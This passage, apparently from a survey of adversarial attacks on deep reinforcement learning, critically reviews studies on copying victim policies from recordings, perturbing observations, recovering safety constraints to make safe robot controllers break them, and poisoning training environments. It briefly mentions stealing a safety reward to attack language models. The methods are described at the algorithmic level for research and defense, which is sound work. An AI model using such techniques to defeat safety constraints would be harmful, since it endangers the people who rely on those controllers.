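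| Zhao and colleagues | Observations and actions in 500 recorded episodes | A network that predicts coming actions | CartPole, Pong, Space Invaders | Random noise |
| Chen and colleagues | States and actions, plus the environment | An algorithm classifier, then adversarial imitation | CartPole for the copy, Pong for the attack | Surrogates trained with other algorithms |

### CartPole copies from two to ten episodes

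Behzadan and Hsu attacked three CartPole policies: a deep Q-network (DQN), an A2C policy and a PPO2 policy. A2C and PPO2 are actor-critic methods, which learn a policy directly and use a separate value estimate to guide training. For each victim, the attacker recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of play, equal to ten, five or two full episodes of 500 steps.

The attacker then trained a copy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a method that other researchers had developed to give an agent a head start before it trains on a real system. The copy learns action values that fit the recorded rewards, while an extra term in the loss pushes the victim's action to the top:

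$$J_E = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the victim took, and the margin $l$ is zero for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the copy values "left" at 10.0 and "right" at 10.5 in a state where the victim pushed right. The penalty is $10.8 - 10.5 = 0.3$, and it disappears once "right" is ahead by at least 0.8. This also gives the attacker estimated values for pushes the victim never made.

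After 5,000 imitation updates on the recordings, the learner starts playing in the attacker's own replica of CartPole and learns from the rewards it earns there. Behzadan and Hsu show 100,000 steps of this training, which they say is too few to reach an optimal policy. Because the finished model learned partly from the victim and partly from its own play, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its usefulness.

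For the transfer test, they used the fast gradient sign method on the copy to shift each of the four numbers in an observation by 0.01. For the pole's angle, that is about half a degree in the usual simulator. Whenever the copy changed its action, they showed the victim the same perturbed observation and counted a transfer if the victim changed its action too. The table gives these counts next to the results of their second attack, which concerns timing. The last column subtracts the points lost from an assumed full score of 500.

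| Victim | Steps recorded | Transfers per 500 steps | Points lost in timing attack | Perturbations in timing attack | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 175 | 490.7 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 78 | 488.1 | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 3 | 486.4 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 156 | 490.9 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 151 | 487.6 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 22 | 487.2 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
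| PPO2 | 5,000 | 174 | 490.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 113 | 487.2 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 75 | 477.6 | 7.3 | 22.4 |

The perturbations transferred much better when the attacker had more recordings. With 5,000 recorded steps, the attacker could change the victim's action on about a third of all steps, whichever algorithm had trained the victim. With 1,000, the share dropped to 15% for PPO2 and less than 1% for DQN.

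The reason is less clear. More recordings may make the copy more like this particular victim, or they may just help the learner get good at CartPole sooner, which recordings of any competent player would do. Behzadan and Hsu could have distinguished these explanations by giving the same learner 5,000 steps from a different CartPole agent. They also didn't test a learner with no recordings.

The counts also combine how often a perturbation fooled the copy with how often it then fooled the victim, so three transfers per episode might mean three successes in four attempts or three in 400. The flipped actions probably never reached the cart, because a handful of wrong pushes ended an episode in the timing attack, yet these episodes lasted 500 steps with up to 175 flips. The transfer test therefore measures changed decisions, but not how much they would have hurt the victim's performance.

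### Choosing when to make the victim fail

The timing attack assumes that every perturbation succeeds. With each of the nine copies, the victims lost between 478 and 491 of their 500 points after an average of 6 to 11 perturbations.

A victim that loses 491 points has survived only nine of a possible 500 steps, so even seven perturbations cover most of the episode. The attackers with 5,000 recorded steps interfered on roughly 77% to 93% of the steps that took place. Nine steps is also about as fast as a CartPole episode can end. In the standard simulator, pushing the cart the same way every time topples the pole in roughly nine or ten steps. An attacker who can dictate the victim's actions could therefore force a left push at every step, use at most about ten perturbations, and nearly match these results without ever having observed the victim. This makes CartPole too easy to test what the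 copy contributes.

Behzadan and Hsu conclude that the attack becomes less efficient when the attacker has fewer observations, but the perturbation counts rise with fewer observations only for DQN. For PPO2 they fall steadily, and for A2C the copy made from the fewest observations needed the fewest perturbations. The quantity the attacker is trained to maximise, points lost minus perturbations used, better supports their conclusion. On that measure, the copies made from 5,000 steps beat those made from 1,000 steps for all three victims, by about 8 points for DQN, 1 for A2C and 11 for PPO2. The averages are reported without a measure of spread, so the A2C difference may be due to chance.

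The two attacks also need copies of very different quality. The DQN copy from 1,000 steps was nearly useless for designing perturbations, with three per episode transferring to the victim, yet the timing attack built on it reduced the victim's score by 486 points. This fits the formal argument that timing depends mostly on knowing the game.

The attacker may also have needed more contact with the victim than the two recorded episodes. In the published procedure, the copy replaces only the table of action values, and the victim itself still plays whenever the attacker does not attack. If Behzadan and Hsu trained the timing policy that way, their attacker trained against the real victim, possibly for many episodes. That requires much better access than having recordings of two episodes.

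### Recognising the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues call their attack the first model extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning, although Behzadan and Hsu had copied CartPole policies a year earlier. Chen and colleagues added a preliminary leak, in which the attacker finds out which algorithm trained the victim.

For each game, the researchers trained 250 shadow models, which are policies the attacker trains to use as examples. They trained 50 with each of five algorithms (DQN and the actor-critic methods A2C, PPO, ACER and ACKTR). They recorded 50 sequences of actions from each shadow model, then trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to identify the algorithm from the actions alone.

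In CartPole the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. It correctly identified 99% of PPO sequences and 95% of DQN sequences, but only 54% of ACER sequences, and it usually misclassified the rest as A2C or ACKTR. In Pong, which has six actions instead of two, the average was 89%. The order of the actions seems to carry much of the information, because a random forest, which is not built for sequences, was right only 45% of the time in CartPole.

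There is a weakness in this test. Chen and colleagues split the recorded sequences at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so sequences from one shadow model could land on both sides. The classifier could then do well by recognising individual models. A further experiment goes some way to answering this. They trained victims with altered settings and ran the same classifier on them:

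| Change to the CartPole victims | Average accuracy | PPO | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 99% | 54% |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 79% | 98% | 58% |
| Learning rate 20% lower | 78.4% | 91% | 52% |
| Twice as many training steps | 80% | 83% | 71% |
| One more hidden layer | 71.6% | 65% | 59% |

Accuracy stayed far above chance, so the classifier had learned something about the algorithms themselves. The drop for PPO with one more layer suggests that architecture matters too, and an attacker usually won't know the victim's architecture. The classifier also can't recognise an algorithm outside its list of five, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

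After identifying the algorithm, the attacker copies the victim's policy using generative adversarial imitation learning. One network, the generator, plays the game. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's sequences of states and actions from the victim's. The generator learns to make its play hard for the discriminator to distinguish from the victim's. Chen and colleagues ran this for 100 iterations, compared the copy's return with the victim's, and started again if the copy fell short. This check requires the attacker to score both policies, but the paper's stated threat model mentions only states and actions.

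On CartPole, over 30 runs, copies trained with the victim's algorithm often reached the victim's score, and copies trained with a different one rarely did. Fidelity was measured by giving the same states to a PPO victim and its copy, sampling 100 actions from each, and computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It was below 0.05 on 97% of states. If one policy pushes right with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, their divergence on the usual definition is about 0.047 bits. So the copy's action probabilities were almost always close to the victim's, though differences of that size could remain.

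A shadow model trained with the same algorithm as the victim behaved quite differently from it. On CartPole, imitation therefore gave the attacker information about the victim's policy that knowing the algorithm alone did not.

### Copying the victim or matching its algorithm?

Chen and colleagues switched to Pong for the attack. They used the fast gradient sign method ($\varepsilon = 0.15$) to compute 1,000 perturbed inputs on each surrogate, tried them on the victims, and averaged the success rates over three repetitions. Their baseline was surrogates trained with the four other algorithms.

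| Victim | Copy made with the victim's algorithm | Best surrogate from another algorithm | Average of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 62% | 30% | 16% |
| PPO | 16% | 15% | 10% |
| ACER | 62% | 17% | 8% |
| ACKTR | 42% | 30% | 22% |
| DQN | 24% | 16% | 11% |

Attacks using the copies succeeded 41% of the time on average, compared with 13% for the other surrogates. An attacker without a copy who happened to use the best of the four surrogates for each victim would succeed 22% of the time. The copies' advantage over the best alternative ranges from 1 percentage point for PPO to 45 for ACER, so no single figure summarizes the gain well.

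The bigger difficulty is that the copies both imitate the victim and share its algorithm, while the baseline does neither. Separating the two effects would require a surrogate trained with the victim's algorithm but without any information from the victim. Chen and colleagues used such a model as a control when measuring fidelity in CartPole, and they already had 50 per algorithm for Pong from training the classifier. They didn't report how well perturbations from those models transfer.

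They explain the result by saying that models from the same algorithm family have closer gradients. That points to the algorithm rather than the copying, since it would be just as true of a surrogate that had never imitated the victim. The CartPole result on fidelity is evidence for the other reading, because same-algorithm models behaved differently there. But CartPole has only four inputs and two actions, and fidelity doesn't guarantee similar gradients. Nobody measured how closely the Pong copies resembled their victims. If those copies were poor, the high success rates in the first column might come almost entirely from the shared algorithm.

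If the algorithm accounts for most of the gain, an attacker can train five surrogates, one for each likely algorithm, without training the 250 shadow models or copying the policy. The owner would then achieve little by hiding the policy's behaviour.

The success rates in the table also depend on the attacker identifying the algorithm correctly. In Pong, the classifier misclassified 31% of A2C sequences as ACKTR, and perturbations from an ACKTR surrogate worked on an A2C victim only 9% of the time. If a copy made with the wrong algorithm is no better than an ordinary surrogate of that type, the expected success rate against an A2C victim is roughly $0.68 \times 62\% + 0.31 \times 9\%$, or about 45% instead of 62%. An attacker could improve on this by recording several episodes and using the classifier's most common prediction, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

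Xiao and colleagues had already run something closer to the missing comparison. Their attacker copies the victim by policy distillation: it sends observations to the victim, records the value the victim assigns to each action, and trains a surrogate to reproduce the pattern. If $q_i$ and $\hat{q}_i$ are the lists of values that victim and surrogate give for observation $i$, the surrogate minimises

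$$\sum_i \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{\hat{p}_i(a)}, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q_i / \tau), \quad \hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{q}_i)$$

The softmax function turns values into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly they favour the best action. The experiments compared this attack with attacks that used surrogates trained independently in the same environment, once with the victim's network architecture and once with a different one. In the driving simulator TORCS, the victim and surrogates were all deep Q-networks, so the algorithm was the same throughout and only the copying differed.

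On TORCS, the copies produced stronger attacks than the independent surrogates, with either architecture. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that copying itself helps. An undisturbed victim earned 1,721 points in TORCS, and the perturbations could move each pixel by up to 5% or 10% of its range. Xiao and colleagues present the scores under attack only as charts, without exact values. They also ran both kinds of attack on Pong, Enduro and two simulated walking bodies, but their written conclusion about copies covers only TORCS.

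The attacker in this experiment also sees the victim's action values, which most deployed policies don't reveal. The copy would presumably be worse without them.

### When queries can replace the copy

An attacker who can see those values can also estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and then down, querying the victim each time, and measuring the change in the output. With images of 84 by 84 pixels, this takes 14,112 queries per frame. On TORCS, Xiao and colleagues found that this attack, too, beat the independently trained surrogates.

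Xiao and colleagues reduced the queries to between about 1,200 and 6,000 per frame, with similar results, by sampling some pixels at random and then exploring only the neighbours of pixels with large gradients. An undisturbed TORCS episode lasts 1,351 steps, so attacking every frame separately would still take at least 1.7 million queries. They class both the original and the sampled version as too slow to run in real time. A trained copy of the policy avoids these queries because it gives the attacker a gradient for each new frame without contacting the victim.

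Even this advantage shrinks if one perturbation works on many frames. Xiao and colleagues averaged the estimated gradients over the first frames of an episode and added the resulting perturbation to every later frame. In Pong, ten frames were enough for a strong attack, which would take about 141,000 queries with the full method. In TORCS, ten were too few, but 60 gave reasonable results. They could also query only the 20% of frames on which the victim's action values differed most, which worked better than querying the frames on which the values differed least.

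So the copy helps partly because the attack itself runs faster and needs fewer queries. Whether it saves queries overall depends on how many the attacker used to make the copy, which Xiao and colleagues don't report.

### Predicted actions and the noise baseline

Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker the least access of all. It had no simulator, didn't know the training algorithm and couldn't query the victim. It only watched 500 episodes, then trained a network to predict the victim's next action from the current observation and a history of earlier observations and actions. The history ranged from 2 to 50 steps, depending on the game.

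Against DQN victims, the network predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in CartPole, 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. For the next ten actions together, its accuracy was 83%, 82% and 97%. These results are impressive for an attacker who only watches, but they would be easier to judge against a simple baseline, such as always predicting the victim's most common action, because some policies often repeat the same action.

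Zhao and colleagues then used the predictor to compute perturbations, using the fast gradient sign method and a stronger method that takes many small gradient steps. They compared these with random Gaussian noise of the same overall size, which requires no knowledge of the victim. In CartPole, the computed perturbations changed more of the victim's actions than noise did. But they barely reduced its score more than noise did, and the same was true in the two Atari games. Zhao and colleagues say that earlier attacks also beat noise only marginally, and that noise should have been the baseline for them.

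More flipped actions don't lead to lower scores, partly because the victim can recover from many of the flips. The attack also weakened as it went on, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the victim reaching states their predictor had not been trained on. Imitation theory predicts this problem with rarely visited states, and it most affects an attacker with no simulator, who can't explore those states alone. The predictor's design may also have contributed. It can use the victim's past actions to predict the next one, but the attacker can perturb only the current observation, so the gradient for that observation may be a poor guide to what drives the victim.

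The result therefore shows only that this kind of copy was no more effective than noise in three games, with scores that varied widely over 20 runs. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite in TORCS, where adding the same random pattern to every frame had little effect and estimated gradients did real damage. The games, the victims and the type of noise all differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

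Still, the criticism applies to the other two studies, because neither Behzadan and Hsu nor Chen and colleagues report a test with noise. In Pong, Zhao and colleagues' victims failed once the perturbation reached an overall size of 0.8, equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 1% of its range. Space Invaders required at least 4.0, or about 5% per pixel. If Chen and colleagues used the same pixel scale, their limit of 0.15 allowed a shift of 15% per pixel, and random noise that strong might well have changed some of the victims' actions too. The low success rates of their mismatched surrogates, some below 5%, suggest that noise wouldn't have changed many actions, but a test would be needed to confirm this.

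Zhao and colleagues did find a use for predicting several actions ahead, the time-bomb attack, in which the attacker perturbs a single observation to change a particular action several steps later. When the perturbation was limited to 0.3 per pixel, the attack worked better in Space Invaders than in Pong, and better against A2C agents than against agents trained with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. With limits above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time for every game and agent tested.

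A shift of 70% of a pixel's range is no longer a small perturbation, though. Success here means only that the later action changed. One wrong action may put the victim on a different path, and that alone can change what it does later, so the success rates mean little without the corresponding rates for noise. The attack also did not depend on copying its targets, because Zhao and colleagues trained the predictor on recordings of a DQN agent and then used it against the A2C and Rainbow agents.

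## Simulator experiments that start from recorded behaviour

An attacker who can't query a policy may still record it in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues' attacker recorded 500 episodes and learned to predict the victim's next action, but did barely more damage than random noise. Other studies have built more effective attacks from recordings, in some cases by learning something besides the next action, such as which states the victim avoids or how its environment responds to it.

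### Eavesdropping on Atari players

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) describes a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which runs the policy and returns commands over a separate channel. The rewards may come from elsewhere. An eavesdropper might be able to read some of these signals while encryption hides the others.

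In all the researchers' threat models, the attacker can read and alter the images but can't interact with the environment, so it can't train a surrogate agent by trial and error. The threat models differ in what else the attacker can observe. For each one, the researchers trained a stand-in for the victim, called a proxy, on what the attacker could record.

| What the attacker overhears | Proxy | What the proxy predicts | Result |
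|---|---|---|---|
| Images only (S) | "Psychic" | The next image | Usually weaker than the imitator, but about equal in Breakout |
| Images and rewards (SR) | "Assessor" | The return the victim will earn from this point | Needs larger perturbations than the imitator |
| Images and actions (SA) | "Imitator" | The victim's action | About as good as a surrogate trained in the victim's environment |
| Images, rewards and actions (SRA) | Any of these, plus a predictor of the image after each possible action | When an attack would do most harm | Better than attacking at random moments, worse than timing by a trained surrogate |

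The image-only attacker is never told which action the victim took, but it can infer the action from the images. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle, the paddle's position in the next image shows which way the victim moved it. A network that predicts the next image therefore has to predict the victim's move, along with everything else on the screen.

Inkawhich and colleagues computed a fast-gradient perturbation that would spoil the proxy's prediction, then showed the perturbed image to the victim. They attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Because they had found that small random noise could ruin the performance of ordinary Atari agents, they attacked only agents trained with noise. These agents had learned to cope with random disturbances, so a drop in their scores probably came from the direction of the perturbation. This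 largely answers Zhao and colleagues' objection that earlier attacks may have worked little better than noise.

The main baseline was a surrogate agent of the same design as the victim, trained in the victim's own environment. The imitator did about as well as this surrogate in all four games. Overhearing the victim's actions therefore gave an attacker no advantage over having a simulator, but it made up for an eavesdropper's lack of one.

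The image-only proxy is a second baseline. It needs little access beyond what the final attack requires, because an attacker must see the images to alter them. The imitator's lead over this proxy is roughly the gain from also observing the victim's actions. In Breakout, the imitator had almost no lead. The researchers attribute this to the game's predictability, since Breakout has no opponent or fish whose movements could obscure the victim's. Encrypting the victim's commands would have protected it very little in that game.

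The attacker used far more recordings than the two to ten episodes that Behzadan and Hsu used in CartPole. It trained each proxy with 2.5 million updates on batches of 64 images, going through each set of 100,000 images 30 times. That works out to about 5.3 million recorded images per proxy, or roughly four days of continuous play at the usual 15 decisions a second. The researchers report no tests with shorter recordings.

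An attacker who overhears everything can also choose when to attack. It predicts the image that would follow each possible action, uses the assessor to estimate each image's value, and attacks when the values differ widely, for instance as the ball nears the paddle in Pong. Over 30,000 steps, this did clearly more damage than attacking at random moments. Using a surrogate trained in the environment to time the attacks worked even better, which the researchers attributed to the assessor's erratic estimates.

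To explain why such different proxies work, they also propose that a proxy's gradient needs to have the same shape as the victim's, up to a scale factor, even if the proxy predicts something else entirely. Demontis and colleagues' formula for the angle between gradients implies much the same. The evidence for this explanation is mostly visual. Maps of the screen areas that matter to each model look similar, but nobody measured the angles.

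### Learning the value of each action from recorded rewards

The assessor estimates how good a state is, but not which action would make things worse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) addressed this with the Robust Sarsa attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker records the victim's states, actions and rewards and fits an action-value function $Q$ to them, so that for consecutive steps

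$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

(Sarsa stands for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) The recordings contain only the actions the victim took, so the fitted values could be badly wrong for any others. The "robust" part is a penalty that stops $Q$ from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. The attacker then searches for the perturbation $\eta$ that leads the victim to the worst action in the true state:

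$$\min_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le \varepsilon} Q\big(s, \pi(s + \eta)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the victim's own policy, and the attacker needs its gradient. The recordings replace only the value function, which an owner may use in training and never deploy. The attack therefore suits someone who has stolen the policy's weights but not its value estimates. Someone with only recordings would also have to build a surrogate of the policy. Comparing Robust Sarsa with the maximal action difference attack from the same paper could show what the recordings add, since that attack uses only the policy and changes the policy's action as much as possible.

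### Recovering a safety rule from 20 episodes

A robot's owner may release recordings of safe behaviour to help others train safe robots. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested whether an attacker could use such recordings to make a robot unsafe. They attacked policies trained by safe reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected return $J_r$ while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost $J_c$ below a limit $d$:

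$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

In their CarCircle task, for example, a simulated car incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends beyond a side boundary.

The attacker has recordings of a safe policy doing the task for 20 episodes, which is 6,000 steps in each of the four tasks built on the Bullet physics simulator. The recordings contain observations and actions but no safety labels. The attacker can't query the victim and doesn't know its parameters. It does have an environment for the same task, including the task reward, and trains its own learner there for 12,000 steps. It builds three models from these materials.

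The first is a guess at the safety constraint, a network $\hat{c}$ that scores observations. In each of two rounds, the attacker runs its learner and trains the network to give $-1$ to observations from the demonstrations and $+1$ to those from the learner, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2B}\left[\sum_{o' \in \text{demonstrations}} (\hat{c}(o') + 1)^2 + \sum_{o' \in \text{learner}} (\hat{c}(o') - 1)^2\right]$$

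where $B$ is the number of observations drawn from each source. The learner then trains on the task reward, with high-scoring observations counted as a cost. The idea is that a learner who doesn't know about a speed limit will drive fast, while the demonstrator never does, so high speeds get high scores. This is an application of inverse reinforcement learning, and it rests on the assumption that the demonstrator and the learner differ because of safety. A learner with only 12,000 steps of practice probably also ends up in odd places because it drives badly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two sets of observations apart is not the same as recognising violations.

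The second model is the surrogate policy $\hat{\pi}$, which is the learner's final policy. The recordings influence it only through the cost. It isn't trained to reproduce the victim's actions, unlike the copies made by Behzadan and Hsu and by Chen and colleagues. The third is a dynamics model $f$, which the attacker fits to the recorded steps to predict the next observation from the current observation and an action.

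At each step of the attack, the attacker tries out a perturbation on these models. The surrogate picks an action from the perturbed observation, the dynamics model predicts where that action would lead from the true one, and the constraint model scores the result. The attacker wants the perturbation with the highest score:

$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \hat{c}\Big(f\big(o_t,\; \hat{\pi}(o_t + \eta)\big)\Big)$$

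The gradient is the product of one factor from each model. Suppose a car is close to a boundary on its right, and only its sideways position matters. Moving one unit further right raises the score by 1. Steering one unit to the right moves the car by 0.1. The surrogate steers left by 0.5 for each unit that the reported position shifts right. The product is $1 \times 0.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.05$. Because it is negative, the attacker lowers the reported position, which makes the car appear further from the boundary than it is. The surrogate then steers away less sharply, and the attacker hopes that the victim will do the same.

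The attacker repeats this calculation 25 times per control step, each time moving every number in the observation by 5% of the limit in the direction that raises the score. As in the fast gradient sign method, each move uses only the sign of the gradient. Only the final perturbation reaches the victim.

### From almost no violations to hundreds

Fan and colleagues attacked one victim in each of the four Bullet tasks and one in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with three perturbation limits per task. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode over 50 episodes.

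| Task | What incurs a cost | No attack | Smallest limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 80.60 ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) | 124.80 ($\varepsilon = 0.20$) |
| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 1.88 ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) | 256.62 ($\varepsilon = 0.20$) |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 27.18 ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) | 54.82 ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) |
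| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 8.68 ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) | 256.14 ($\varepsilon = 0.20$) |
| MetaDrive | Driving above 10 km/h | 0.01 | 7.73 ($\varepsilon = 0.003$) | 11.93 ($\varepsilon = 0.007$) |

Bullet episodes last at most 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost. A cost of 257 in CarRun therefore means the car was breaking a rule for about 86% of the maximum episode length. The effect in MetaDrive was much smaller, about 12 steps of speeding in an episode that can last 1,001 steps.

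The MetaDrive attack would be hard to notice from the victim's return, which was 256.5 without an attack and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 under the three perturbation limits. In DroneRun, the return was 1,137 without an attack. Under attack, it rose from 829 to 964 as the limit increased, while the cost rose from 9 to 256. An owner would probably notice the lower return, but might think the most dangerous attack was the mildest because it reduced the return least.

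Total cost can also be misleading. In DroneCircle, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. A drone whose flight ends early can't accumulate much cost, so the total fell at the higher limits. For this reason, the main results for DroneCircle stop at a limit of 0.05.

### How much did the recordings contribute?

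In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and limit, the attack caused more cost than either kind of random noise that Fan and colleagues tested. In seven of those, it also beat two attacks that use the victim's own reward and cost critics. A critic trained alongside a safe policy may have seen few violations and so be a poor guide to causing them, so this result doesn't mean that an attacker is better off knowing less.

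The three failures were CarRun at the smallest limit and DroneRun at the two smaller limits. Control experiments at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ help to explain the DroneRun failures. The researchers either kept the recovered constraint or replaced it with "scrambled" constraints, which they trained after shuffling the labels that separate demonstrations from learner observations. A scrambled constraint has the same form as the recovered one but contains no information about what the demonstrator avoids.

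| Mean cost at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Full attack, through the surrogate | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Scrambled constraint, victim's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Recovered constraint, victim's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

(The full attack's figures average 50 episodes and the others 20, so small differences mean little.)

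In every task, the cost was 20 to 183 points higher with the recovered constraint than with the scrambled ones, so the recovered constraint contains information that helps an attacker cause violations. But both of these attacks used the victim's gradients, which an attacker with only recordings wouldn't have. The control therefore measures how much the constraint helps someone who already has the policy.

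Comparing the last row with the full attack shows how much the attacker lost by relying on a surrogate. The loss was almost nothing in CarCircle, but in DroneRun the cost fell from 267 to 66, about half of what random noise caused. The constraint was evidently good enough for DroneRun, so the surrogate was the problem, at least at this limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$ the full attack worked in DroneRun too.

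A second set of controls kept the surrogate and the dynamics model but replaced the constraint with one of three simpler scores, which measure how much an observation differs from the demonstrations. The recovered constraint did better than the best of these scores in 9 of 12 Bullet conditions. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$ in CarCircle, it caused a cost of 96.8, compared with 62.6 for the simpler score. In CarRun, the costs were 58.5 and 32.3, and the simpler score was no better than noise. Since the simpler scores also come from the recordings, this comparison is evidence that recovering a constraint is a good way to use them, but it doesn't measure how much the recordings add.

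For that, the simulator experiments would need an attacker with the same environment and task reward but no recordings. Such an attacker could train a surrogate at home and guess the rule, because "stay in the corridor and don't speed" isn't hard to guess for a car. It would probably do better than random noise, in which case the gain over noise overstates the gain from the leak. The researchers' surrogate is already largely home-trained, and demonstrations from other policies worked about as well as the victim's own. Both facts suggest that the recordings reveal the rules of the task more than the habits of one victim. (The robot trial does include attacks with other objectives on the same surrogate.)

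The success rate may also depend on the choice of victim. The attack using the victim's own demonstrations beat random noise in 9 of 12 conditions in the main Bullet experiments, but in 19 of 33 on a wider set of independently trained Bullet victims.

*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar chain for language models trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker infers a safety reward from a model's outputs, then uses it to attack the model.

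### Watching a learner, then changing its world

An attacker can also use recordings against a victim that is still learning. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked an agent that was learning to cross a grid of hilly terrain. The agent loses a point per step, and its chance of moving to a neighbouring cell depends on the difference in height. The attacker raises and lowers cells to make the path it has chosen for the agent the best one, without changing the agent's rewards or observations.

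The attacker is also a reinforcement learning agent. At intervals it examines the victim's current policy and adjusts the terrain. It is penalised for any distance between the victim's behaviour and the target behaviour, and for the changes it makes to the terrain. It practises on a proxy learner before attacking the victim. In the version that starts from recordings, the attacker can't see the victim's policy, so a network compresses the victim's recorded states and actions into five numbers that describe its current behaviour.

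The attacker practised on a Q-learning agent, then used these descriptions against victims that learned by two other methods, Sarsa and Monte Carlo. The researchers measured success as the share of target states in which the victim chose the attacker's preferred action. The attack was eventually as successful as one with full knowledge of the victim, but it took longer, partly because the attacker had to collect recordings first. However, in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Xu (2023) notes that the attacker had full knowledge of the training environment and lacked knowledge only of the victim.

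Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed this requirement by inferring both at once. An encoder turns one recorded trajectory $\tau_1$ into a short description $z$. Two decoders then have to use $z$ to predict the victim's actions and the environment's responses in a different trajectory $\tau_2$ from the same stage of learning. Training maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a') \in \tau_2} \Big[\log p(a' \mid s', z) + \log p(s' \mid s, a, z)\Big], \qquad z = \text{encoder}(\tau_1)$$

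The use of two trajectories prevents the encoder from simply memorising one. If $z^*$ describes the behaviour the attacker wants, $e_0$ the original environment and $e_i$ the environment after $i$ rounds of changes, the attacker's cost in round $i$ is

$$c_i = (1 - \omega)\big(1 - \cos(z_i, z^*)\big) + \omega\, \frac{\lVert e_i - e_0 \rVert}{\lVert e_{\text{limit}} - e_0 \rVert}$$

where $e_{\text{limit}}$ marks the largest permitted change and $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about leaving the environment as it was.

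On the hilly grid, this attack was about as successful as the 2021 attack, which had full knowledge. Within 500 episodes, an attacker that had practised on a Q-learning agent led Q-learning and Sarsa victims to the target policy and a Monte Carlo victim 80% of the way there. Learning to infer the hidden information lengthened the attacker's training by about 20%, from 19 to 23 hours. The changes to the terrain were substantial, at 54% on the study's normalised scale when the attacker ignored their size ($\omega = 0$) and 40% when $\omega$ was 0.5.

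The second test was LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The attacker adjusted the wind every 80 episodes to make the craft hover by the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. A DQN victim adopted this behaviour after two adjustments, a PPO victim after three, and a victim trained by a simpler policy gradient method after ten.

These counts rely on a questionable measure of success. The researchers counted a victim as poisoned when the encoder's description of its trajectory was more than 90% similar to that of the target trajectory. The attacker trains to increase this similarity, so it could in principle score well by exploiting flaws in the encoder. The researchers also state that the DQN and PPO victims went on to hover in the original environment. This is more convincing evidence, but they report no success rate for the hovering.

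The environment is "unknown" only in the sense that the attacker doesn't know the equations that govern the terrain or the wind. It can still change both and watch proxy agents learn under the changes. On the grid, it needed 300 to 800 rounds of this practice, depending on $\omega$. Few attackers on a real system could practise this much without a good simulator of it.

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021) provides a theoretical counterpart for attacks that alter rewards. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the learners or the environment and sees only the learners' actions. The paper proves that its attack on a sequence of learners can come close to the best existing attack with full knowledge.

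All three studies compare an attacker who has to infer the hidden information with one who already has it. This shows how little is lost by inferring the information, but none of the studies reports an attacker who skips the inference, so they don't show how much the information helps. In the 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues argue that the environment determines which policy is best, while the learning algorithm affects only how quickly an agent finds it, so an environment that misleads one agent should mislead others. If so, an attacker might do well by recording the terrain changes that worked on its proxy and replaying them against the real victim without watching it.

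## Experiments that compare attackers with different knowledge

To measure how much a leak helps an attacker, researchers need a control in which the same attacker has the same perturbation limit, method and access to the task, but not the leaked information. Few studies of attack chains include this control, and much of the useful evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

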